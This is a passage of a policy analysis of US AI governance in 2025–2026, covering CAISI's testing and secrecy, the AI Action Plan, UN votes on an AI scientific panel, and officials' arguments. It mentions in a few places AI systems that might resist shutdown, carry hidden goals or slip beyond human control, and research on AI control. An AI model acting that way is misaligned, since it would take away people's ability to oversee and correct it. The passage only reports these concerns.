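That alarm came in the spring of 2026, but it helped CAISI little. Anthropic had built Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software flaws on its own, and had restricted access to approved partners. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order asking developers to voluntarily give the government access to such models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. According to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026), officials decide which models qualify by measuring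 their skill at cyberattacks with a classified benchmark. Biological and chemical dangers, which Lutnick had listed a year earlier, do not trigger the review.

This work seemed to suit CAISI, the main government body that tested models before release. In May the center had announced that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company while officials finished the order. The Wall Street Journal reported, in an article reprinted by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, that the White House told the center to take the announcement down. According to the article, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, then told it to stop publishing its assessments of models while they put the order into effect. The article relies on unnamed sources, but AP later also found that publication had stopped.

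CAISI went on testing models internally. Some officials were upset with Cairncross because they thought the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI sided with CAISI and called for it to have more money and responsibility. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House, warned that overzealous testing by any agency could slow the release of new models.

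The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the testing framework, but it did not release the document, the measures it would use or a starting date, as Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. That month, members of Congress began asking why CAISI's reports had stopped. The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for the papers under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government that month. Cairncross's office still declined to hand over key documents afterward, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

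Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers could help attackers, and developers can train their models to pass a test they have seen. But neither reason explains why the government would withhold a general description of its own procedure. Secrecy also prevents researchers in other countries from checking or disputing the results. Under Biden, the institute was supposed to develop a science of AI safety that other countries could use, and even the DeepSeek evaluation was public.

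In late September 2026, Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications, and CAISI got its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The order uses the term differently from researchers. For now, the term covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

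The center has released the DualChem benchmark and its October guidance on AI agents under its new name, but it has stopped telling the public how particular frontier models perform on its tests.

In November, two former officials told AP that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the administration could alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the arrangement.

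## What does the AI Action Plan say about risk and international bodies?

On 23 July 2025, seven weeks after Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute, the White House published its AI Action Plan and gave the renamed center, CAISI, much of the work on AI's risks. The plan treats several dangers as serious, including AI-assisted biological weapons and models whose behavior nobody can reliably predict, but it describes them as threats to American security and never to humanity. It also criticizes the international bodies that deal with AI, while calling for American diplomats to keep using them.

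### A race for "global dominance"

Three officials signed the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025): Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser; David Sacks, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser. Trump's January order had given them 180 days to produce it, according to *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University.

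The AI Action Plan begins by declaring that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It compares this with the space race and argues that the country with the largest "AI ecosystem" will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. It also quotes Vance's Paris speech. The plan uses the word "dangerous" only for the Biden administration's actions on AI.

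The plan has three pillars. The first, on innovation, covers deregulation, openly available models, wider use of AI and scientific research. The second covers building data centers, power supplies and chip factories. The third, on diplomacy and security, covers exports, export controls, international bodies and the testing of frontier models. The plan contains over 90 federal actions, according to Steakin's (2025) ABC News report, *Trump administration's new artificial intelligence plan focuses on deregulation, beating China*. More than half belong to the first pillar, and one concerns international governance bodies.

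The law firm McDermott Will & Emery, in *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025), described the plan's contents as "nonbinding policy goals". Trump gave parts of it legal force on the day of its release by signing three executive orders. Their titles, listed in *The US Aims to Win the AI Race* (Mok, 2025), refer to promoting exports of the "American AI Technology Stack", speeding up federal permits for data centers, and preventing "Woke AI" in the federal government.

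AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviews the plan and the three orders in *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*. He explains that the export order lets companies propose packages of chips, models, security and applications for sale abroad and ask for federal help, including financing. The "Woke AI" order allows agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers can meet the neutrality rule by disclosing material such as the standing instructions they give their models. None of the orders carried out the plan's sections on risk, so those sections depended on agencies finding the will, staff and money to act.

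### The passages on danger

The plan has no chapter on risk, but relevant passages appear in all three pillars. In the third, officials warn that the most powerful models may soon pose "novel national security risks", such as help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. They tell CAISI to test for these risks, which largely repeats the assignment Lutnick gave the center in June.

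The AI Action Plan gives a new reason for testing American models. It argues that because the United States leads in AI, the risks in its models are likely to be a "preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon have. This is a sensible reason for a security agency to run tests, but it covers only part of the problem. A model that helps a terrorist make a weapon is already dangerous, whichever country built it. Someone who sees its risks mainly as a forecast of China's abilities will worry more about how soon China catches up than about whether to release the American model.

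The tests are voluntary, and the plan does not specify what the government should do if a model fails. Mowshowitz was delighted that the section existed, but asked how the government would make sure it tested models before their release and what it would do if it found a problem. Elsewhere, the plan suggests that regulators should over time explore using test results when they apply existing law, which is the closest it comes to enforcement for frontier models.

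The section on biosecurity is tougher. Officials warn that AI could help malicious people make pathogens, and propose screening orders for genetic material. Companies that sell custom-made DNA can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. The plan would require every institution that receives federal research money to use suppliers that do both, and the government would enforce the rule "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". Suppliers would also share data on suspicious customers, which could help catch malicious buyers who have no federal grant. These measures would protect people against a dangerous model from any country, and officials add that the United States should work with allies to get other countries to adopt them.

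The AI Action Plan calls for incident response, which means preparing for AI systems that fail or come under attack. Under the plan, CAISI and NIST would work with industry on standards for emergency teams, and the government's cybersecurity playbooks would cover AI. The concern is damage to "critical services or infrastructure", such as a faulty system disrupting a power grid. The plan does not discuss AI systems that resist being shut down, so the guidance on AI agents that CAISI and other agencies issued in October 2026 was broader than anything the plan had asked for.

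The passage that comes closest to the concerns of AI safety researchers is in the first pillar. Officials admit there that the inner workings of frontier models are "poorly understood" and that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. They ask DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, to lead a program on three subjects:

- interpretability, which means working out what happens inside a model;
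- AI control, which in safety research means stopping a model from doing serious harm even if it tries to;
- adversarial robustness, or resistance to inputs that someone has designed to make a model misbehave.

The AI Action Plan does not define "AI control", so it may use the term loosely. Its stated reason for the research is that unpredictable models are hard to use in defense and other work "where lives are at stake". It does not give fear of losing control of AI as a reason. The stated motive may affect which projects get funded, since a general may only need to know that a model works reliably in a particular weapon. But a method for detecting hidden goals in a model would be useful whatever the reason for funding it.

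Officials also narrowed the harms the government should study. They told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a guide for organizations that use AI. Some of those subjects had been prominent in Biden's order.

### What the plan leaves out

A search of the full text for the vocabulary of the global AI safety framing finds very little.

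| Term | In the plan? | Closest passage |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction, existential | No | "Novel national security risks", including weapons |
| Superintelligence, artificial general intelligence (AGI) | No | Future breakthroughs that may "transform what is possible with AI" |
| Loss of control | No | Research on "AI control systems" |
| Humanity | No | "Human flourishing", promised to "the American people" |
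| Safety | Only in "safety-critical" | "Secure", "robust" and "resilient" systems |

(AGI usually means AI that can match people at most cognitive tasks.)

The first row is weak evidence of a break with earlier policy, because the Bletchley declaration and Blinken's speech had not mentioned extinction either. The plan's omission of loss of control and "humanity" matters more. Biden's order had covered loss of control, and the officials behind the plan describe people outside the United States mostly as allies, customers or adversaries.

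The AI Action Plan includes a duty to "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI" among the principles it applies to all three of its pillars. Loss of control could fall under that duty, although the plan does not assign the monitoring to any agency.

The officials had probably heard the arguments for worrying about superintelligence. Harlan Stewart, whom Mowshowitz cites, pointed out that Sacks had described AI as a "potential successor species". Mowshowitz thinks the plan's writers were trying to prepare for AGI and its dangers as well as they could without announcing it. That would explain why a document about winning a race includes research on AI control. But this is a guess about motives, and the text also supports a simpler reading, that the military wants models it can trust.

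Pethokoukis (2025), in *Trump's New AI Plan Is Necessary but Insufficient*, found the omission troubling even though he supports the administration's aims. Writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, he agreed that AI does not need comprehensive regulation. But he called the plan "conspicuously silent" on AGI and superintelligence, and feared it left the country exposed to machines that could outthink their makers and act against their wishes. His objection matters because it does not depend on the global AI safety framing, since an American who cares only about American security has the same reason to worry about losing control of an American model.

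### International bodies

The AI Action Plan covers international bodies in one paragraph, under the heading "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies". It lists several that have proposed frameworks or strategies for AI, including the UN, the G7, the G20, the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency that sets technical standards. It says the United States supports "like-minded nations working together" to encourage AI that reflects their shared values.

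The AI Action Plan says that too many international efforts to govern AI have promoted burdensome regulations, or vague "codes of conduct" with cultural agendas that conflict with American values. It says others have been influenced by Chinese companies that want to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

Although the heading mentions China, only the last complaint is about it. Mok, a researcher at Stanford, thinks the regulations and codes annoyed the administration more than Chinese influence did. Officials do not say which codes they mean. The G7 had written one for AI developers, and Blinken had listed it among American achievements seven months earlier.

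In these complaints, officials object to the burden of the rules, the values behind them and the countries influencing them. They do not complain that warnings about AI are exaggerated, or discuss whether advanced AI endangers everyone.

The AI Action Plan's one recommendation on international bodies is for the State and Commerce departments to use the American position in diplomatic and standard-setting bodies to "vigorously advocate" for approaches that promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. To follow it, diplomats would have to attend meetings, propose texts and support candidates. Rubio was already doing some of this. According to Mok, he had endorsed Doreen Bogdan-Martin, the American head of the ITU, for a second term a year before the election. But the United States had also recently withdrawn from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science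 and culture. The administration was evidently choosing between UN bodies by how useful they were.

The plan stops short of rejecting global governance of AI outright, since it does not tell American diplomats to block it. In Paris, Vance had likewise accepted international rules as long as they encouraged AI. At the UN in September, American officials came closer to opposing all global governance of AI. The plan did limit its offer of cooperation to "like-minded" countries, whereas Biden's order had promised to promote safety principles with competitors too. Officials did not mention the UN scientific panel, the Global Dialogue or the international network of AI safety institutes.

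The AI Action Plan called for allies to adopt American export controls on chips and other sensitive technology, and suggested tariffs as one way to press those that did not. It also recommended agreements among small groups of countries over "sole reliance on multilateral treaty bodies". The administration was therefore willing to ask other governments for binding commitments when the aim was to hold back China.

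Mowshowitz makes a strong argument against the plan's passage on governance bodies. A country in a race might reasonably take fewer precautions at home because it fears falling behind, but an international standard also applies to its rivals, so it can let everyone take precautions without losing ground. Officials applied their domestic priority, promoting innovation, in the one setting where the race gives them less reason for it. They could have replied that China would sign such a standard and ignore it, but they do not make that argument in the plan.

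Three days later, at a conference in Shanghai, China published its own plan, which sounds much closer to the global AI safety framing. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) describes AI as an "international public good that benefits humanity" that brings unprecedented risks, and says countries can make it safe only through global solidarity. One of its 13 points covers risk assessment, testing, interpretability research and sharing information about emergencies. Another makes the UN the "main channel" for digital governance and supports the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. Yet like the American plan, it does not mention extinction, superintelligence or loss of control, although it calls for "controllability", and its commitments are just as general. It also omits China's own efforts to win the AI race. Mok calls it a charm offensive meant for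 foreign readers, with the harsher strategy in other documents. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* describes it as part of a long campaign to bring AI under state control and win votes from poorer countries. In July 2026 China released another plan, on AI ethics, which it also placed within a UN framework, according to CADE's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026).

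### How people received it

Many people who worry about AI risk were relieved by the plan. *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan*, published that week in the newsletter Transformer, reported that almost everyone its writer had spoken to was pleasantly surprised. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, called the plan "cautiously promising", and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI was "pretty happy" with much of it. They and others liked the research on interpretability and control, CAISI's continuing role, the biosecurity rules and the support for chip export controls. Frazier (2025) also wrote in *What Comes Next in AI Regulation?* that the safety community had "generally applauded" the plan, based partly on several social events in Washington.

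Low expectations explain some of this. The newsletter Transformer said it had expected the plan to ignore AI's risks. Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 letter calling for a pause, saw steps in the right direction but called the plan a "missed opportunity" to discuss loss of control, and "at best a start". Transformer added that companies still had no obligation to test their models.

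Industry was enthusiastic, mostly about other parts of the plan. In endorsements archived by the American Presidency Project, the chip designer Arm welcomed the plan's help for data centers and exports, and Aaron Levie, head of the software company Box, liked its focus on AI's "positive benefits". R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* praised the plan's "try-first" attitude to AI but criticized its rule on ideological bias as unnecessary regulation.

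Anthropic, whose chief executive had signed the 2023 extinction statement, was unusual in concentrating on risk. In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, it praised CAISI's testing and the research on interpretability and control. It wanted more on catastrophic risks, including a rule that leading developers publish how they assess and manage them. It also accused the administration of undercutting its own plan by allowing Nvidia to sell H20 chips to China. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that complaint because it competes with Chinese developers, but allowing the sales was inconsistent with the plan.

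In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, Democrats in Congress complained that the plan had no regulatory structure and could punish states that wrote their own rules. They also mentioned AGI, which the White House had not.

Other critics doubted that the government could carry out the plan. In Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* (2025), Raj Korpan pointed out that the administration had canceled more than 1,600 grants from the National Science Foundation, an agency it now expected to help with research on interpretability and control. Frazier noted that NIST had lost many staff and that the House of Representatives proposed to cut the Commerce Department's budget by 2.5%. Writing for the Atlantic Council, Kenton Thibaut welcomed the aim of countering China in international bodies but warned that deep staff cuts at the State Department threatened the offices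 that knew those bodies best. These objections have held up fairly well, given CAISI's small budget and its trouble keeping a director.

A year later, the conflict between selling American AI abroad and guarding against its dangers became clear. On 12 June 2026, the administration directed Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of security concerns. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* (2026) contrasted this order with the goal of exporting American AI, at a time when other countries were already seeking alternatives. The Commerce Department lifted the ban less than three weeks after imposing it, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

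## What did the US say and do at the United Nations?

On 26 August 2025, five weeks after the White House published its AI Action Plan, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly meeting on how to govern it. The United States let the resolution pass without a vote. A month later Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralized control of AI by international bodies, and he listed existential risk among "ideological fixations". In February 2026 the United States forced a vote on the panel's members and lost it by 117 to 2. The panel's powers had not changed since August, so American policy had changed, or at least the Americans cared more about the issue.

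### A resolution without a vote

Governments agreed in September 2024 to set up both bodies, as part of a UN agreement called the Global Digital Compact. The General Assembly settled the details almost a year later in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which the Assembly's library record lists as "Adopted without vote". Secretary-General Guterres, who had been asking for the two bodies since at least December, warmly welcomed the decision.

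Adoption without a vote means only that no government asked for one, so some may still have disliked the text. A United Nations press summary of the meeting, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, includes speeches on AI from Iraq, on behalf of the developing countries' bloc, and from Denmark, on behalf of the European Union, which welcomed the consensus. It includes no American remark on the AI text, but the Americans may have spoken, since such summaries leave out a good deal.

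At the same meeting, the United States demanded a vote on a routine text about cooperation between the UN and the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. It cast the only vote against, with 114 countries in favor and 19 abstaining. Its representative complained that texts like this duplicated other work and distracted the UN from its core mission of peace and security. She did not make the same complaint about the AI panel, although she could have, and her colleagues made it less than six months later.

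It is unclear why the Americans treated the two texts differently. The AI resolution is mild, and the AI Action Plan, published a month earlier, called for diplomats to argue for American values in international bodies but did not call for them to block new ones.

### What the two bodies can do

The UN scientific panel has 40 members, who serve for three years and do not represent their governments. The Secretary-General picks candidates from an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, so neither the United States nor China can fill the panel with its own experts. Candidates must disclose their financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest.

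The panel's main job is to write a yearly report on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, based on existing research. The Assembly wanted the reports to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". For example, the panel could conclude that some models help novices make a pathogen, but it should not tell governments to ban those models. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate science for governments, works under a similar rule.

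The panel has no authority to test models, demand documents from companies, inspect data centers or fine anyone. It can only persuade, which depends on governments trusting its science.

The Global Dialogue is a conference held for up to two days a year, alternately in Geneva and New York, and open to governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. The Assembly gave it seven subjects, including human oversight of AI systems, help for poorer countries, human rights, and open AI models, which the Trump administration also promotes. Another is "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, a phrase from the resolution that American diplomats drafted in 2024. The co-chairs write a summary afterwards.

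Neither body was designed mainly around the global AI safety framing. The resolution mentions risks but does not warn of catastrophe, extinction or loss of control. It limits both bodies to civilian AI, so neither can address autonomous weapons, the danger that Guterres and many governments raised most insistently at the Security Council the following month. The Assembly gave them no new budget and told the Secretary-General to support them from existing resources and donations from governments and others.

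### Trump's offer on biological weapons

President Trump addressed the Assembly on 23 September and mentioned AI only briefly, in a passage about biological weapons. He blamed reckless experiments abroad for the Covid pandemic and warned that many countries were still doing dangerous research on man-made pathogens. He announced that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons, and would develop an AI verification system that everyone could trust. He said he hoped the UN could play a constructive role. He added that people thought AI could be one of the great things ever, but it could also be dangerous.

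The offer was ambitious because the convention has never had inspectors or any other standing system for checking whether governments obey it. Governments spent years negotiating such a system, and the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

Trump did not explain how his system would work. AI might help analysts search scientific papers, trade records and satellite images for signs of a hidden weapons program. But a laboratory making vaccines uses much of the same equipment as one making weapons, so inspectors would usually still have to go inside to tell which it was, and governments would have to agree to let them in.

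Trump proposed using AI to detect another danger, which would put no limits on AI itself. But he had asked governments to act together against a threat to people everywhere, and had suggested that the UN could have a role. His science adviser spoke to the Security Council the next day in a very different tone.

### The Security Council debate: Bengio's warning

South Korea held the Council's presidency in September and called a debate on AI and international peace and security. Speech-recognition software produced the transcript, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), which contains errors such as "Joshua Vencio" for "Yoshua Bengio". An account by UN press officers, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, matches the transcript on the main American statements, apart from small differences such as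 "existential risks" for "existential risk".

Bengio, who had signed the 2023 extinction statement, was one of two computer scientists invited to open the debate. He spoke by video as chair of the International AI Safety Report. He began by saying that if the trend in AI's abilities continued, some systems could surpass most people at most cognitive tasks in five to ten years. He added that companies had started using AI for AI research, which might speed up progress further.

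He then argued that scientists "still do not know how to design AIs that will not harm people" and will always follow instructions. If AI became more capable than humans before anyone solved this problem, it could end up "irreversibly outside of anyone's control, putting humanity as a whole at risk". He asked governments to plan for this most extreme form of loss of control even if its probability was small.

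Bengio presented this as one possible future and did not estimate how likely it was. His evidence that the problem already existed was weaker than his argument about the future. He mentioned chatbots that had endangered people in mental health crises and tools that made deepfakes easier to produce, but operators can still switch off a chatbot that gives terrible advice.

He described two other dangers, which depend much less on forecasts about superintelligence. People could use AI to make chemical or biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or spread disinformation. And a few companies or countries could gain enough power from AI to dominate everyone else.

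His proposals were also fairly practical. He wanted much more research on safe AI, and better technology for checking that countries were keeping any agreements they made, because governments that distrust each other will not rely on promises. He mentioned a call for international "red lines" that he and about 200 others had published that week. He spoke to the Security Council by video about risks to all of humanity.

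The other expert, Yejin Choi of Stanford University, was more concerned that a handful of companies in a few countries build the most advanced models, and that most of the world would be left out. She asked governments to fund smaller systems that learn from less data, and better AI for speakers of languages other than English.

### Kratsios's reply

Kratsios spoke directly after China's vice foreign minister. He thanked both experts and then summarized the AI Action Plan, which he had signed. He did warn that improper use of AI could "erode deterrence" and strengthen "systems of political control and social engineering". These are dangers from hostile or oppressive governments, like the ones Vance had described in Paris.

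"We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control," he said of AI governance. He put his hopes in free citizens, the "prudence and cooperation of statesmen" and independent nations. At a summit in New Delhi the following February, he said more bluntly, "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

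Kratsios also claimed that broad overregulation encourages centralization, stifles innovation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyranny and conquest". He did not explain how rules would lead to tyranny. Presumably, he meant that if rules are expensive to follow, only the biggest companies and governments can build AI, and whoever controls those few builders has enormous power. Bengio had warned of the same concentration of power a couple of hours earlier, but he thought governments needed more oversight to prevent it.

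Kratsios then described "Ideological fixations on social equity, climate catastrophism and so-called existential risk" as "dangers to progress". Vance had not addressed existential risk in Paris, and the AI Action Plan never mentions it. Kratsios explicitly dismissed it, just after Bengio had explained it to the same audience.

Kratsios gave no argument for calling the worry about existential risk ideological. Yann LeCun had also rejected existential risk in front of the Council in December 2024, but he made a claim about the evidence, which other scientists could dispute. Calling a worry ideological is a claim about the people who have it. Kratsios may have meant that the risk isn't real, or only that it gets too much attention. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* favors the first reading and takes the speech as a sign that the administration doubts there are large-scale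 risks that would justify global rules.

Either way, the dismissal is awkward because the AI Action Plan acknowledges that frontier models are poorly understood, which is close to one of Bengio's premises. A person can accept that premise and still think extinction very unlikely, but "ideological" is a strange word for a concern based partly on it.

Kratsios also differed from other speakers about which law should apply. Guterres had asked for a binding ban, by 2026, on weapons that select and kill people without human control, and many delegates discussed international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. Kratsios did not respond to the proposed ban, but promised that American uses of AI for national security would meet the standards for privacy, civil liberties and transparency "found in the laws of the United States".

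He finished by promoting American technology, saying the United States would help allies build "sovereign AI ecosystems" with secure American products. He recommended "dealmaking and diplomacy" as the way to shared prosperity. Nine months earlier, Blinken had asked the Council to help set and eventually enforce norms on AI.

### What the other governments said

President Lee Jae-myung of South Korea, who chaired part of the meeting, cited Geoffrey Hinton's comparison of today's AI to a cute tiger cub. Lee said it might grow into a predator that devours us or into a beloved companion. He thought that if AI brought about humanity's downfall, the cause would probably be a failure to agree on common global norms. He rejected any attempt to turn back technology and thought the wise choice was to compete for national interest while cooperating for humankind.

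Lee's position resembles Biden's policy and shows what Kratsios left out. It is harder to know whether rivals would keep an agreement about shared dangers.

David Lammy, Britain's deputy prime minister, talked more dramatically about AI's power than almost anyone. "Super intelligence is on the horizon," he told the Council, and warned that malign actors could obtain new chemical and biological weapons. His answer was "resilience", meaning learning to use the tools and building them into society safely. He called for new safeguards on military AI and pointed to Britain's AI Security Institute and its support for Bengio's report. He did not mention the UN scientific panel or the Global Dialogue, so Britain seemed to take the dangers seriously but have little enthusiasm for the new bodies.

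China was far more enthusiastic about the UN than the United States was. Ma Zhaoxu, its executive vice foreign minister, called the Council's role in AI governance "indispensable" and supported a "central role" for the UN. He welcomed both new bodies, asked that AI remain under human control, and promised 200 training programs for developing countries. He also attacked "high fences around a small yard", a phrase for American controls on technology exports. China's ambassador had used a very similar phrase in December. As in its July plan, China offered general support for global governance and said little about any limits it would accept on its own AI.

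Russia's representative said that racing to outpace rivals with a poorly understood technology, without equal effort on safety, could, "like the arms race, pose an existential risk to humanity's future". Kratsios had just dismissed concerns about existential risk, and the Russian representative was now raising them against the US policy that Kratsios had defended. Russia is an adversary of the United States and was behind in the AI race, so it had good reasons to criticize that policy whatever the danger.

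Yet the Russian representative did not want the Council to deal with the problem. He doubted that AI in general fell within its mandate, and complained that Western states were overrepresented among its 15 members. He also disliked the Bletchley and Paris summits, which he considered exclusive. He said he was not hostile to the UN, which he thought should coordinate work on AI, and he welcomed the panel and the Dialogue. The Americans and the Russians both resisted a larger role for the Council, but Russia wanted the discussion in forums where every state has a seat, while the Americans did not want international bodies to control AI at all.

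Some governments did want something closer to what Kratsios was attacking. Panama's foreign minister urgently asked for an international regulatory framework for AI's development and use, with independent audits. Sierra Leone wanted global rules to limit the power of a few countries and companies. Even Karol Nawrocki, Poland's nationalist president and a Trump ally, thought the Council could lead in writing rules for AI in armed conflict and "enforce standards" on its use against people.

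Kratsios was opposing real proposals, but he blurred the difference between proposals and existing institutions. "Centralized control" would mean something like an international agency that licenses the training of large models and punishes developers who ignore it. Nobody had created one, and the bodies that governments had created the month before could only publish reports and hold meetings. Amandeep Gill, the UN's envoy for digital and emerging technologies, replied to the Americans that regulation would stay with states.

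### The vote on the panel's members

On 12 February 2026 the Assembly considered the 40 experts Guterres had recommended. It might normally have approved the list without a vote, but the United States asked for a recorded vote, which makes each government's choice public.

The American representative expressed a "strong objection" to the panel "as currently constituted", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She called the panel and the Global Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*, an AP report in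 the Star Tribune, identifies her as Lauren Lovelace, a counselor at the US mission, and quotes her as saying that AI governance "is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate".

The Assembly appointed the panel by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine said it supported the panel but objected to the Russian expert, who it said managed a leading state-owned bank. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favor, along with Russia and China. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not record a vote, so the result shows how isolated the American position was, but not that the whole world was eager for the panel.

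Lovelace's reasons were different from Kratsios's. According to the UN's summary of her remarks, she objected that the UN was the wrong place for the work and that countries would compete over this technology. Those objections would apply whatever the 40 experts thought about the dangers of AI. The summary does not mention existential risk or any complaint that the experts were alarmists.

Her claim that the UN was trying to regulate AI does not fit the resolution, because the panel writes summaries of research. Yet she had some reason to think that other governments hoped for more. Uruguay's representative, who spoke just after her for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, recalled the bloc's calls for "comprehensive international frameworks" on AI. Spain's representative, who had helped to negotiate the August resolution, said that AI demanded governance frameworks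 "that no State can build by itself". A government that opposes binding rules could reasonably worry about a panel that others see as a first step toward them. The US could also have joined the panel's supporters and argued for keeping it purely scientific. Britain more or less did this when it asked the panel to publish its procedures for weighing evidence and handling disagreement.

The vote did not affect the appointments, and Mexico and the developing countries' bloc both said they regretted it. The United States was not withdrawing from UN committees in general. At the same meeting, the Assembly appointed an American, Paul Hanna, to the Joint Inspection Unit, which audits the UN system, and nobody asked for a vote on his appointment.

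The panel then chose its two co-chairs. One is Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, and the other is Bengio, the scientist whose warning Kratsios had dismissed in September. The Assembly had created the panel without the power to prescribe anything. Bengio cannot write the report alone, and the panel's 40 members may not share his fears, but his position will probably not make the White House more sympathetic.

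### Geneva

The Assembly had scheduled the first full Global Dialogue for Geneva in 2026, alongside AI for Good, a yearly summit run by the ITU, the UN's technical standards agency. Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia were its co-chairs. Bengio and Ressa briefed the Assembly in New York on 19 June, when the European Union said it was looking forward to their first report, which the panel was due to present at the Dialogue.

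In February, Lovelace had set out the American position on the Geneva meeting when she objected to the Dialogue as well as the panel. At the Paris summit, leaders had to sign a declaration or visibly decline. In Geneva, governments would make speeches, hold discussions and hear the panel's report, and the co-chairs would write the summary, with no declaration to sign and no list of names to vote on. A government that disliked the exercise could stay away or attend and argue, but it could not veto the outcome.

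The AI Action Plan's instruction to "vigorously advocate" for American approaches in diplomatic bodies would favor attending. So would the administration's interest in the ITU, whose American head Rubio had endorsed for a second term. But taking part would lend some legitimacy to a meeting that the United States had just called an overreach.

American opposition could matter more in 2027, when the Dialogue moves to New York. Its co-chairs must then consult governments to reach "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance, and diplomats could dispute the wording. The Assembly has also scheduled a review of the Global Digital Compact for its session beginning that September, when it may decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue on their present terms.

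## What reasons did the administration give, and do they hold?

American officials gave much the same reasons for their position from Vance's speech in Paris to Kratsios's speech in New Delhi a year later. Some were objections to safety rules of any kind, including American ones. Others concerned only international bodies, and one was an outright dismissal of the most serious warnings. Officials usually gave each reason in a sentence or two, without explaining the reasoning behind it.

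### Incumbents and their rivals

Vance's question about incumbents depends on an argument about costs. A safety rule often costs a small company nearly as much to follow as a large one, so it hurts the small company more. Because large companies know this, a government should suspect that those asking for safety rules want protection from competitors. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry bends regulation to its own benefit.

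In Paris, Vance cited Europe's data protection law. He said smaller firms had to pay endless legal costs or risk massive fines, and that some blocked European users. This is the best part of the argument because it does not depend on anyone's motives. A badly designed rule could do just as much damage even if the people who asked for it were sincere.

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, replied to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark on X on 14 October 2025 by accusing the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He also blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups. Clark called the accusation "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor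 accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the charge and aligned himself with Vance, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

A company can profit from a warning that is true, as smoke alarm makers do when they warn about fire. Many people who warn about AI also have no product to protect. Yoshua Bengio, who warned the Security Council about loss of control, runs a non-profit that is trying to build safer AI. Biden's reporting rules mostly avoided burdening startups, since they applied only to models above a very high threshold of computing power.

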